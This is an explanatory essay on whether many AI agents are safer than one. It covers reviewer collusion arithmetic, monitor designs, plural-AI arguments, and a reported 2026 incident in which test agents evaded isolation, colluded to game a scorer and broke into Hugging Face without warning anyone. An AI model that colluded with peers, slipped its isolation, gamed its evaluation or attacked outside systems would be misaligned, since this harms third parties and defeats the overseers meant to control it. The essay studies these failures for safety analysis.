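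| Knowledge | All of them know the situation | They lack shared knowledge of it |

Suppose an AI proposes a plan with a hidden flaw that would benefit both itself and the AIs that review the plan. Each reviewer gets 10 points if the flaw gets through and 1 point if it reports the flaw. It gets nothing if it keeps quiet and another reviewer reports the flaw. If a reviewer on a panel of five thinks each of the others will keep quiet with probability 0.8, it can expect 10 × 0.8⁴, or about 4.1 points, from keeping quiet. On a panel of twenty, it can expect only 10 × 0.8¹⁹, or about 0.14 points, so it does better by reporting.

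If the reviewers are copies of one model and know it, each can expect the others to decide as it does. A reviewer that keeps quiet then gets 10 points however large the panel is. Adding reviewers therefore helps much less if they are all alike.

Drexler argues that developers already have ordinary reasons to create the conditions in the right-hand column. Competing systems produce better proposals, and varied critics catch more mistakes. Restricting communication avoids unwanted dependencies, and a fixed model that doesn't remember earlier problems gives more stable results. Drexler would also divide large projects into separate jobs. Some AIs would compete to propose plans, others would compete to find flaws in them, and people would use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, while other agents would monitor the work and report to people.

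This is a good design for getting useful answers from untrusted AIs, provided that the critics can spot the flaws. Critics that share a blind spot will miss the same flaw even if they aren't colluding. But the design is closer to the combined arrangement than to a population of agents acting for themselves. One honest critic can stop a collusive plan only because people wait to hear from the critics before they act. If agents can act without permission, those that want to collude can leave out the honest ones.

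Somebody also has to enforce the limits on communication and memory. This is feasible inside one organisation but much harder across an open market, where agents from many companies work for days, remember what they have done and message one another.

### The case for plural AI

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, computer scientist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) makes a political case for having many AIs. Naam considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI and wants AI capabilities spread widely. Naam thinks competition between several companies with closed models would be much less risky than one dominant laboratory, and that models anyone can download would further reduce the danger of monopoly.

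In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam describes the alternative as a "singleton", a single extremely powerful AI built by the most trustworthy people, who also happened to get there first. Its safety would depend entirely on how well they designed it. If they made a mistake, or turned out to be less trustworthy than people thought, nobody else would have the power to correct them. In a plural world, other people and their AIs might have that power.

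Naam would like developers to use their AIs to check one another's AIs, and argues that wide access gives defenders the tools to secure their own websites. He accepts that open models will do some damage, as every technology has, but thinks the proposed restrictions could lead to totalitarianism.

Asked what would change this view, Naam named a world in which "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This concession matters because some experts think such a world may be close. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Patel (2026) reports that Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows progress. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. This is one person's estimate, and overthrowing a government is not the same as causing extinction.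 But a defence of plural AI now has to address very powerful individual systems rather than assume they are far off.

Christiano also wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the superintelligence, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Rivals can therefore make AI less safe by putting anyone who stops at a disadvantage. Naam could reply that a laboratory without rivals might not stop either, and that nobody could then force it to.

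### Containing one harmful agent

The more agents there are, the better they must be at containing each other's failures to be safer than a single AI. Suppose that a single AI has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a disaster that nothing could stop. Ten independent agents that each have the same chance of starting a disaster are safer only if the others stop more than about 90 per cent of the disasters that any one of them starts. With a hundred agents, they have to stop more than about 99 per cent.

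The comparison changes if whoever controls the single AI also has a 5 in 100 chance of using it to seize power permanently. The total risk from the single AI is then about 6 in 100, and ten agents are safer if they can contain more than about 40 per cent of the disasters. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But much of the disagreement between Naam and supporters of a single, tightly controlled AI is about what values to give them.

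Containment depends partly on how many resources defence requires compared with attack. If well-behaved agents control 99 times as many resources as a harmful one, they can protect everyone when defence requires up to 99 times as many resources as attack, but not when it requires 1,000 times as many. More agents can help, since they add defenders as well as possible attackers, but only if the defenders use their resources to protect other people.

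Naam's argument also depends on whether defenders have time to respond. If an agent steals money, a bank may be able to reverse the transfer, and defenders who find a flaw in a widely used program can share the fix with everyone. If an agent helps somebody release a new disease, defenders may not learn of it until many people are ill. The argument is therefore most convincing for computer security and least convincing for sudden, irreversible harm.

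Defenders also have to understand the agents they are watching, and too much diversity could make that harder. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) predicts millions or even billions of very different autonomous agents. Like Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, Minai thinks complete alignment is impossible in principle, because the autonomy and creativity that make an agent useful also allow it to deceive and disobey. In Minai's view, developers can at best hope for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

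Minai asks whether AI developers could keep to a limited set of well-understood designs, much like biological species, instead of allowing an "uncontrolled diversity" of models. If 1,000 agents were split evenly among five designs, researchers could study each design thoroughly, but a flaw in one could affect 200 agents. Shared flaws might be rarer if all 1,000 agents were different, but nobody could study them all as closely. Minai's compromise looks reasonable when containment depends on recognising strange behaviour quickly.

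### What competition rewards

The mix of agents will also change over time, because successful agents acquire more money and computing power and people make more copies of them. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith (2025) asks whether good values might be inherently disadvantaged when competing with other values, such as "locust-like" ones.

Suppose two agents start with equal resources. One puts everything into growth and doubles its resources every year. The other spends some of its resources on avoiding harm to people and grows by 90 per cent a year. After 50 years, the first has 13 times as much as the second. The population would have lost its balance even though neither agent had attacked the other.

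Competition can instead help careful agents grow faster than careless ones, if customers avoid agents that cause harm and courts fine their owners. But customers and courts can punish only the harms they notice. An agent that hides the harm it does, or shifts it onto people who aren't its customers, may still have an advantage. The argument for competition between agents therefore depends on laws and institutions that the agents do not control, and on people keeping those institutions working as the agents become more capable.

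### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and a large group began to cooperate. Many of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

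The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their reasoning and actions.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

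OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also identifies the main cause as an internal research model that the company had not intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models had reduced safeguards. The agents' behaviour may therefore not be typical of everyday AI products.

According to a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. They thought the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the cheat they had found days earlier would probably have worked. Agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and tended to help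 their peers.

Some agents risked or deliberately ended their own attempts at the test to get information for the group. The reviewers in the earlier example report a flaw when it improves their own score, but these agents were willing to lower theirs. A designer who relies on rewarding defectors would have to make sure that the agents care more about the reward than about helping one another. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this explains their behaviour.

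A website about the attack, *The Hugging Face Incident*, covers 1,206 agents. At least 20 considered whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating or hacking, and three considered warning a human. According to the site, METR looked for any attempt to warn people and found none. At least one agent declined to join the attack, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of METR's report, but its refusal did not stop the others.

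Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. There is no sign that other agents stopped the attack.

The incident shows that a large number of agents does not by itself provide a check. Most of Drexler's other conditions favoured collusion, so the incident is not a counterexample to his argument. The agents were nearly identical, communicated freely, dealt with one another repeatedly and could collude without every agent taking part. But OpenAI had meant to isolate them, so a design that depends on restricted communication has to keep working when agents look for ways around the restriction.

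The figures are weaker evidence of how a typical agent would behave. METR studied only agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so agents inclined to cheat were probably overrepresented. The investigators also had to rely for much of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception, so the searches could have missed something.

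If the 1,200 agents had decided independently, the lack of any warning would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 400 such agents would give one. But the agents read one another's messages, and new arrivals joined an effort already under way. The participation of 700 agents is therefore much weaker evidence of what one agent would do alone than 700 independent decisions would be.

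The incident also cannot show whether a more diverse population would have behaved better. GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, joined in too, but it came from the same company and made up only a small share of the group. It would be useful to run similar tests in a properly sealed environment, some with copies of one model and some with a mixture of models from several developers. Researchers could let the agents communicate in half of the runs and count how often an agent warned a person.

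Diversity might help most with such warnings, because a single warning can be enough. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of alerting a person, at least one would do so about 70 per cent of the time. If they were copies that all made the same choice, the chance of any warning would still be 1 in 1,000. But the agent giving the warning would need a way to reach somebody who would believe it and could stop the others in time.
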